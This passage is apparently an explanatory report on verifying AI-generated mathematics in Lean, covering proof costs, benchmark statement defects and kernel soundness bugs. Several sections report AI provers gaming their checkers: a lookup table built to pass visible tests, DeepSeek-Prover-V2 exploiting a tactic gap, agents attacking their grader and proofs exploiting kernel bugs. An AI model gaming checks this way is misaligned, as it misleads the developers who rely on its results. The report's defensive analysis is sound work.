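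The term "reward hacking" for the whole gap probably overstates how much of it comes from gaming the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without exploiting anything. For example, an agent may have tried to build the whole database and made a mistake in how joins and groups interact. The lookup table, however, has no plausible use except to pass the tests. The gap of 43 to 48 points therefore measures how far the visible results can mislead a developer, not how often agents cheat.

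Hidden tests catch both kinds of failure, but only as long as the developer doesn't use their results to choose among candidates.

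## How much search strength a proof requirement costs

A developer who uses hidden tests to choose among programs gradually loses the benefit of hiding them. Lean's checks don't become less reliable with repeated use, but they require the generator to write a formal proof, which is usually harder than writing an ordinary one. On some problems the generator only needs more attempts, but on others it produces nothing Lean accepts, even though it could have found a good argument in English.

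### Where the cost arises

Someone has to state the problem in Lean before the search for a proof can begin, and the difficulty of this varies enormously. One result in OpenAI's October release is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that its Lean statement takes only nine lines, because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in algebraic geometry, is far harder to state. According to Xena, a draft of its Lean statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary definitions.

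Missing theorems can add even more work than missing definitions. An ordinary proof can cite a published result in one line, but a formal proof has to derive it unless the library already contains it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument uses a deep theorem that Mathlib did not have. All of Mathlib has 2.5 million lines and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

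Even with a good library, a formal proof has to include every step that a mathematician would leave to the reader. Lean rejects an attempt that has the right idea but leaves one routine lemma unproved, just as it rejects an attempt with no useful idea.

### Making up the loss with more attempts

Consider again the generator that is right once in 1,000 attempts, and suppose that its formal proofs succeed a tenth as often. The table compares its chances of submitting a correct proof. The middle column uses the earlier learned verifier, which accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones:

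| Attempts | Ordinary proofs, perfect judge | Ordinary proofs, learned verifier | Formal proofs, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.7% | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 8.7% | 99.3% |

The formal search needs ten times as many attempts to do as well as a search with a perfect judge, so more compute can make up the difference. But nobody has a perfect judge of ordinary proofs. The formal search does better than a search with the learned verifier after about 910 attempts, and it never submits a wrong proof.

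The proof requirement is much less worthwhile on easy problems. If the generator is right half the time, the same learned verifier accepts an answer after about two attempts, and 99% of the answers it accepts are correct. A formal search that succeeds once in 20 attempts needs about 90 attempts to have a 99% chance of success.

A proof requirement may increase compute by more than the number of attempts suggests, because formal proofs are longer. If each one uses five times as many tokens, a tenfold drop in success rate means a fiftyfold increase in compute. The calculation also assumes that formalization makes every problem harder by the same factor. If a fifth of the problems in a set involve concepts that nobody has defined in Lean, the formal search can't solve more than 80% of the set, however long it runs.

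### The 2025 Olympiad

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad allows a rough comparison on the same six problems. That July, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of them in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, for 35 points out of 42. Former medallists graded its proofs. Liu reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned the same score, which was officially certified.

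Systems that wrote formal proofs eventually solved as many problems. Harmonic reported that its prover Aristotle solved five. ByteDance reported that its Seed-Prover solved four in three days and a fifth afterwards, whereas contestants have nine hours in total. A year earlier, AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of the three problems it solved. By 2025, the proof requirement no longer reduced the best score on this contest, but it could still increase the time needed from hours to days. The systems also differed in their underlying models and compute, so the proof requirement may not account for all of the extra time.

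The gap has narrowed similarly on Putnam competition problems. AlphaProof's best result on past problems, 56.1%, was far below DeepSeekMath-V2's near-perfect score on the 2024 contest. In December 2025, ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover 1.5 had proved 88% of PutnamBench, a standard set of Putnam problems stated in formal languages. A single contest and a collection spanning decades are not equally hard, so these percentages give only a rough idea of the remaining gap.

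### How quickly the cost fell in 2026

Formalizing a known proof used to take human experts years. Hales led the formalization of his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres in three dimensions is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. The formalization took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

In March 2026, Math Inc. announced that AI had formalized the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions, about a week after announcing the eight-dimensional one. The 24-dimensional proof also came to about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. The two arguments are too different to compare the work involved by length, but progress was rapid. Hales notes that six months earlier, people had to help Math Inc.'s system whenever it got stuck on the prime number theorem, a nineteenth-century result.

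On 4 September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The theorem's first proof, from the 1990s, draws on several areas of modern number theory. The AI generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the length of Mathlib. It is unclear how much of that length is necessary, given how much the Riemann hypothesis proof later shrank.

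Outsiders also need a lot of computing power to check code of this size. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs Xena, tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He succeeded only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Formalization now takes less effort for individual mathematicians too. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that formalizing a paper with AI was far from trivial in February and that the code was of very poor quality. But Taylor and a collaborator had two of their papers in Lean within a month, and by November more than a dozen of their colleagues had done the same. Taylor had learned enough Lean in about ten hours of classes to check that the formal versions were faithful. Barkallah and colleagues' estimate of months or years of expert effort is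 therefore out of date in at least some fields, even outside the AI companies, for mathematicians with access to one of the strongest models.

Some of the remaining work only has to be done once. Taylor's colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to build a reusable library for Banach lattices, a branch of functional analysis, and covered the core theory within two months. Later papers in the field can import those definitions and theorems instead of rebuilding them. This works only if the code is good enough to reuse, so its quality matters even after Lean has accepted it.

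### Formalizing only the best candidate

A proof requirement can apply to the whole search or only to its result. AlphaProof works in Lean throughout, so every step it tries is formal. AlphaProof Nexus, a later system that uses AlphaProof for individual subgoals, attempted 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and their variants, and resolved nine. Those nine came from seven problems, and *FrontierMath Erdős* counts only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved.

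For its ten results in August, OpenAI instead had the model find each argument in ordinary language and formalize it afterwards. This can be far cheaper because the system does not have to formalize most of its failures. Suppose that an attempt in English costs $1 and succeeds once in 1,000 times, while a formal attempt costs $5 and succeeds once in 10,000. A purely formal search then costs $50,000 per theorem on average. A search in English with the learned verifier from before takes about 1,050 attempts to produce a correct proof that the verifier accepts, and the verifier also accepts about ten wrong proofs along the way. Trying to formalize every accepted proof at $500 each brings the total to about $6,800. Searching in English remains cheaper until each formalization costs about $4,200.

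As in other proof-checked searches, the learned verifier's false acceptances only waste money. Its false rejections still matter because nobody will try to formalize the rejected proofs. By contrast, a search in Lean is expensive from the start, but an error message can expose a false lemma before the generator builds on it.

The calculation assumes that every correct proof can be formalized, but a single AI agent often fails to formalize long ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeanMarathon* that formalizing a paper may require hundreds of interdependent lemmas and definitions, and changing one definition can break proofs far away. An agent that misstates a lemma can spend hours on valid proofs that don't help prove the main theorem. Agents also tend to be overconfident when they review their own work.

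LeanMarathon divides the work among four types of agent. One reads the paper and writes a skeleton in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Another, which cannot edit the file, compares the skeleton's main theorems with statements supplied by people. Once these match, agents of a third type prove the lemmas in parallel, each taking one whose prerequisites are already proved. A fourth type repairs mistakes that involve several lemmas. Each change must pass an automatic check before it enters the shared file, so most errors damage only a small part of the project.

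The system formalized all seven target theorems from two recent papers on Erdős problems, plus supporting results, for a total of 258. Aristotle, working as a single agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. Two papers are a small test, and the approach depends on the library already covering the subject. It reduces the work of organizing a long formal proof, but not the work of supplying a missing theory like the one behind the 1.2 million lines for unit distances.

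### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release shows what a strong search produces when results don't have to be formalized before publication. The model attempted about 4,000 open problems, and the 722 manuscripts cover 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues count 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so by their count the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted.

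Estimates of the share of papers with Lean code vary. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put it at 42%, which would be about 303 papers. In November, Xena put it at around 45%, or about 325 papers, but also referred to 290 theorems with Lean code. These figures are probably compatible, because OpenAI promised further formalizations after the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and several papers can contribute to one theorem. About 38 of the 290 theorems have code that does not cover the paper's main result, which leaves about 252 with code that does.

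If OpenAI had published only fully formalized results, it would have withheld more than half of the papers. That is an upper limit on the loss from this requirement, because some of the withheld papers may be wrong and OpenAI could formalize others later. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) records a warning in the repository that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

The three papers that OpenAI withdrew the next day all lacked Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that the unformalized papers are less reliable. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. There was only one independent mistake, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 55% chance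 of being in one without Lean code.

The two groups of papers probably also differ in other ways. One of the withdrawn papers concerned Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Stating this case in Lean would require some of the same definitions that Mathlib lacks. If papers without Lean code tend to come from fields with poor library coverage, a difference in error rates might partly reflect the difficulty of those fields.

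Estimates of the error rate also depend heavily on what counts as an error. The three withdrawals are less than 1% of the papers without Lean code, and OpenAI had repaired 14 other papers within days. Readers had barely had time to check the rest. OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent flags possible errors and another tries to confirm them, examined 11 of OpenAI's preprints on prominent problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, said the main conclusions survived revision. These figures suggest that flaws in the written arguments may be common and false main theorems much rarer. A reliable estimate would require experts to read a random sample of the papers in full.

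### Problems that still resist

*FrontierMath Erdős* measures what current models can do when only a formal proof counts. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that seemed especially interesting and difficult. Volunteers had already stated 50 of them in Lean. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the translations. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

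The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. In all, it resolved five of the conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

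More compute clearly helped with problems 1, 548 and 571, which Astra solved only some of the time. A few more attempts would probably not have been enough for most of the other 56 conjectures. If each attempt at them had even a 2% chance of success, 172 attempts would have produced at least one proof 97% of the time.

The benchmark cannot show how many failures were due to the formal proof requirement. Astra may have found no correct argument, or it may have found one and reached the spending limit while formalizing it. Distinguishing these cases would require giving the same model the same problems and budget, asking for ordinary proofs, and paying experts to referee them.

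A cost comparison suggests that requiring a formal proof is not always prohibitively expensive. The benchmark run cost $300 per attempt and had a 3% success rate, so each resolved conjecture cost about $10,000, including the formal proof. OpenAI says that an average result in its October release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 problems with a result cost about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000. The benchmark's figure falls within this range, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI used an unreleased model, counted partial results and chose different problems.

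Replacing the proof requirement with problems that have short, checkable answers would exclude most of mathematics and create other difficulties. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes two benchmarks in which models produce an object, such as a graph or a formula, and a program tests it. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it agrees with a precise numerical value, which is strong evidence but not a proof. FrontierMath: Open Problems removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Its creators also estimate that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. With formal proofs, a false conjecture is still a fair problem because the model can disprove it.

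But a benchmark that requires a formal proof or disproof excludes some mathematics too, because some conjectures need concepts that Mathlib lacks. Other questions fit the format badly. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each number. A model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture in the benchmark implies a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture, although mathematicians would often accept that as settling the matter.

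## Whether proof checkers stay sound when AI searches against them

A formal proof is worth the extra work only if the checker never accepts an invalid one. But a proof checker is a program and may contain bugs that a strong search can find. Even a very rare bug can matter on the hardest problems, because valid proofs may be rarer still. Suppose a generator hits a bug once in ten million attempts. If it finds a valid proof of a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, only about one accepted proof in 10,000 is invalid. If it finds a valid proof only once in a billion attempts, about 99% of the accepted proofs are invalid.

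A proof checker's verdict depends on the logic, the kernel that implements it, and the surrounding software that compiles the proof and reports the result.

### The logic

If Lean's logic contained a contradiction, even a perfect kernel would accept a proof of anything. Such a contradiction is very unlikely. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showing that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if a slightly extended version of standard set theory is. The extension adds infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino prove that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in the extended set theory.

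For some theorems, a reader who relies on a Lean proof needs to assume only that Lean's logic is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, Lean could verify a counterexample by a finite calculation. A Lean proof of the conjecture would contradict that calculation, so if Lean is consistent and proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) applies this reasoning to the claim that a program never does something forbidden. Other kinds of theorem require the stronger assumption that the logic proves only true statements.

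### Bugs found in 2025 and 2026

The known faults were programming mistakes. In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, learned to exploit one such mistake in the software around Lean's kernel. In Lean versions before 4.20, one tactic could report success while leaving a gap in the proof, without the usual warning about `sorry`. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the kernel had not checked these theorems in the ordinary way. The fault therefore lay outside the kernel, but anyone who relied on the reported success would have counted the proofs as valid.

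*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes a system that tries several plans for a proof and returns more often to plans whose attempts compile. Vamshi and Yang ran it on PutnamBench with three provers, then listed the axioms behind every compiled proof. Some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs had compiled and passed a text search for `sorry`, but still depended on the axiom that `sorry` adds. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 proofs found by simple sampling and 11 found by the search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19. Counting such a proof as a success raises the score of the plan that led to it. This might explain why the search produced more of them, but Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search method.

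*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using corrected versions of Lean, checking the axiom list, and applying the strictest available checks during training. An audit at the end of training can remove bogus proofs from the results, but by then the model may have learned to write more of them.

Kernel bugs are more serious because a proof that exploits one can have a normal axiom list. In early 2026, a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

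Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's Lean code contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a missing check in the kernel's handling of a complicated kind of type definition. The missing check made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including the conjecture itself.

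Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers proposed a fix one hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026). A corrected version came out the same day.

According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the disproof playfully, not as a serious mathematical claim, to launch a company whose product relies on a different, formally verified checker, and reviewers easily saw that it cheated. But the bug also affected Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs, and the code passed a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda. Nanoda lacked the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, which its developer had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof exploited both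 bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI soon found several more bugs with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five affected people who used Comparator without an additional checker. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) added three more, all found through adversarial testing with AI. An OpenAI agent used one of these to write two separate proofs of a contradiction.

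The security company Trail of Bits found another fault in Lean while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The logical definition of a function for extracting part of a text conflicted with its compiled code. For one extreme input, the definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the company used this conflict to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory problem in about three hours and the remaining mismatch in five days.

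This trick works only if a proof relies on the compiled code being correct, which adds an extra axiom to those the proof depends on. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written for Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault, but the proof depends only on the three standard axioms, so it cannot have used the trick.

### What each defence covers

De Moura argues against trying to prevent such attacks by restricting *metaprogramming*, the feature that lets Lean code change how other Lean code compiles. The Collatz code needed this feature to send a malformed definition directly to the kernel, but an attacker could also write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions whatever their source, and it should run in a separate process.

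Comparator provides this separation. It compiles the untrusted code in a sandbox, which restricts the code's access to the rest of the computer, and exports the proof as data. It then compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, checks the axioms, and has a kernel check the exported proof. This blocks several of the faults described above:

| Fault | Layer | Does Comparator catch it using only Lean's kernel? |
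|---|---|---|
| Gaps reported as finished proofs | Outer software | Yes |
| Hulin's bug | Kernel | Yes |
| Bug behind the Collatz "disproof" | Kernel | No |
| Conflicting text function | Compiled code | Yes |

Running the kernel in a separate process protects it from interference but can't correct a mistake in the kernel's rules. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists Comparator's assumptions, which include a secure sandbox and a correct kernel. If the user also turns on nanoda, only one of Lean's kernel and nanoda needs to be correct.

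Additional checkers help most when their developers write them independently. Nanoda avoided the official kernel's Collatz bug because its code was different. Another checker, lean4lean, had the bug because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design. Agreement between lean4lean and the kernel would therefore have added little assurance on this point. Users also need current versions, as the week-old copy of nanoda showed.

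The Lean Kernel Arena runs a public collection of checkers on the same test files. Some files contain bogus proofs that every checker should reject. For example, Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* contains a wrong rule for calculating with whole numbers. A correct checker derives the rule itself and rejects the file's version, which a faulty checker would accept. The arena now also tests for the Collatz bug. These tests make known bugs less likely to return or to appear in new checkers, but they may miss unfamiliar ones.

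A formal proof that the checker itself is sound gives a stronger guarantee. Carneiro has been building such a proof for lean4lean, and the unfinished work has already exposed a soundness bug. At the time of the Collatz episode, the proof did not cover the kind of type definition involved. De Moura says that trying to complete that part would have revealed the bug behind the episode.

Con-leche, the verified checker that mathematicians used on the Riemann hypothesis proof, already has a proof of this kind. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. Roughly, each type corresponds to a set and each proof to a member of that set. A contradiction corresponds to a set with no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction.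 This rules out programming mistakes like the Collatz bug, and the checker is still fast enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

The guarantee still assumes that the set theory is consistent, which Lean cannot prove for a theory at least as strong as its own, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have hidden an error. But other checkers can test the same proof, and an attacker cannot alter it to suit each new target. Because con-leche runs as compiled code, the compiler and the software that runs it also have to work correctly.

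Breitner dealt with much of this last risk by having AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust. The verification tool Aeneas then proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler bug that affects con-leche is very unlikely to affect con-ron in the same way. Lean now comes with both, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and one command checks a project with all four and the official kernel.

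New checkers sometimes reject valid proofs or stop without a result. When Sutherland ran the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean on the Riemann hypothesis proof, both stopped because they did not support one of the proof's definitions. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. This kind of failure wastes time but doesn't let a false theorem through.

Project size is becoming a bigger obstacle to external checking. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura reports proposals for libraries of over a billion. External checkers currently have to process an entire exported project, which won't be practical at that scale. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

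### Whether an AI would attack Lean unasked

People found most of the kernel bugs by deliberately using AI to look for them in Lean. It is less clear whether an AI system whose task is to prove a theorem would look for a bug instead. De Moura says AI systems in training sometimes exploit implementation bugs. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* describes a related incident outside mathematics in July 2026, in which AI agents attacked the program grading them before they attacked anything else.

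Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. The only apparent cases he had seen were publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 may not be a counterexample, because training can reinforce a tactic that happens to earn a reward without the model ever looking for a bug. But an accidental exploit does as much damage as a deliberate one for a developer who needs valid proofs.

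*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet on this question between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max is betting that within a year, an AI-generated proof of a supposedly important result will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users before they find a flaw. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement. Max points out that reinforcement learning has often produced models that cheat. He suspects that OpenAI may have found some of its Lean bugs because a model was already exploiting them in training, though no public evidence confirms or rules this out.

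Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects models to cheat but thinks experts will catch them quickly. To escape notice, an exploit has to look normal under every inspection, and most are too fragile for that. For instance, writing out the malformed definition from the Collatz code as ordinary Lean source produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Experts can also examine the exported proof safely.

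This argument is good for famous results, which attract many careful readers. It is much weaker for training, where a model may write millions of proofs that nobody reads. Even published proofs don't always get a full audit. In November, Xena noted that for many of the papers in OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet systematically run the tests needed to trust AI-generated Lean code, although there was no reason to expect failures.

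### Kernel bugs and learned verifiers' errors

Until it is fixed, a kernel bug can be worse than a learned verifier's errors. A learned verifier with a false acceptance rate of 1% still rejects most wrong answers, but a generator that has learned to exploit a kernel bug might get any statement accepted. However, such a complete failure is easier to detect. A developer can mix false statements into the training problems and stop the run if the model "proves" one. A learned verifier normally accepts a few wrong answers, so a few such acceptances don't indicate a new problem.

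Kernel bugs are also few enough to fix one at a time. Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs between late July and mid-September 2026, after an unusually intensive search, and there may well be more. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz episode, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. But fixing a kernel bug removes that mistake for every theorem, whereas retraining a learned verifier can remove some errors and introduce others.

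After developers fix a bug in a proof checker, anyone with a stored proof can check it again. A valid proof should still pass, perhaps after small changes to suit the new version, and one that depended on the bug will fail. A better learned verifier can also recheck old proofs, but when its verdict differs from the earlier one, someone still has to find out which is right.

For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for checking it in Lean 4.36, three releases after the version Alpöge used. The check doesn't require compiling the 17 million lines again, but it needs about 100 gigabytes of memory.

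## Whether the proved statement is the intended one

However many checkers accept a proof, they confirm only that it proves its formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement means what people wanted to prove. Kevin Buzzard gives a small example on Xena, where Fermat's Last Theorem appears in this form:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, the statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because a false statement can be well formed.

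This mistake would do little harm, because a sound kernel would reject every attempted proof. A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author excluded zero but accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4. The statement would be true and fairly easy to prove, because it follows from the case n = 4, which Fermat proved. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name would think it covered every n.

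Searches on hard problems tend to find statements that were accidentally weakened, because these are easier to prove. Suppose volunteers state 100 open problems in Lean and accidentally make five of them too easy. If a prover solves four of those five and two of the other 95, two-thirds of its proofs are of the wrong theorem, although 95% of the statements were right. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a real case in which the prover Aristotle resolved Erdős problem 124 in a weaker form than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

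### Lech's conjecture and the simple groups

Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the paper's. Buzzard counts around 38 such cases among the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard has the impression that it published some formalizations before they were complete.

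A mathematician who reads Lean can usually spot such a mismatch quickly. Spotting one is much harder when the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, as the classification of finite simple groups does. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

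The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups filled about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

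The statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Mathlib lacks most of these definitions. They belong to Tau Ceti, a library in which AI writes everything under human direction, according to Reservoir. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

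The proof is evidence that the list leaves out no group. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean would have rejected the proof. But the proof does not protect against a list that includes too much. If the definition of an infinite family let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove.

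### How often benchmark statements are wrong

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* searched for mistakes in 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems. Its automatic checkers produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate of a defect, such as a counterexample. These totals are not error rates, because the same problem can appear in several versions and many warnings only point to a risk. The results for one version of each collection are:

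| Collection | Problems | Warnings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F (an early Lean 4 version) | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The high warning count for ProverBench comes almost entirely from 199 uses of unproved axioms, which a prover may be able to cite instead of finding a proof. Most of the other warnings concern arithmetic. Lean returns a value for every operation, so 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 is also 0. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something unintended in Lean.

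Other statements are *vacuous*, which means that their assumptions can never all be true. One CombiBench problem was meant to define the smallest period of a sequence by assuming that no smaller number was a period. But 0 is a period of every sequence, since shifting a sequence by nothing leaves it unchanged. The assumption was therefore impossible, so any conclusion could be proved from it.

Automatic checkers miss most defects. An audit reported in *Ground False* found that 104 of 367 ProofNet statements were false and another 100 were not false but differed from the original problem. Together these make up 56% of the collection. The automatic checkers had certified only five defects in a set of nearly the same size. Judgements of faithfulness are partly subjective, so another audit might count the second group differently, but the 104 false statements alone are 28% of the total.

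Such defects can raise or lower a prover's score. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a test of two small provers on 20 unprovable statements. Both scored zero, but after people corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates on ProofNet. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound.

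### Ways of checking a statement

The most direct check is for someone who knows both the subject and Lean to read the statement and every definition it uses. Even careful readers can miss a small difference. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. His statement let c depend on the packing, but the intended one required a single value of c for all packings. In both versions, the bound for any single packing approaches π/√18 as r grows, but only the intended version limits the error c/r for all packings at once.

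A definition can also be tested by proving facts that should follow from it. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and eight infinite families, then proves that these groups are simple and have the right number of elements. Two of the families contain different groups of equal size, so Höhn also counts certain classes of elements to tell them apart. These results apply to Höhn's own definitions, so using them to check Axiom's statement would require a proof that the two sets of definitions describe the same groups.

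Another approach is to use a prover to try to disprove the statement, as AlphaProof did in training, or to derive a contradiction from its assumptions. This would immediately detect the error in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It cannot detect a statement that is true but weaker than intended, so even a perfect disprover would have found only about half of the unfaithful statements in the ProofNet audit.

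A language model can compare the formal statement with the original problem, but it is itself a learned verifier and can make errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, with a separate check for each of six types of error. The model found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Those rates imply roughly 320 warnings in 552 checks, about 240 of them false. The model was much better at detecting wrong definitions than mistranslated assumptions or conclusions. Newer models probably do better.

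False alarms are tolerable if a person then reads the flagged statements. Missed errors matter more if an AI system keeps rewriting a statement until the learned verifier approves it, because the system may settle on a statement with an error the verifier cannot detect.

### Attaching a specification to a program

Programs need the same scrutiny, because a proof of correctness covers only the properties in the specification. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the specification is part of the program:

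```dafny
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
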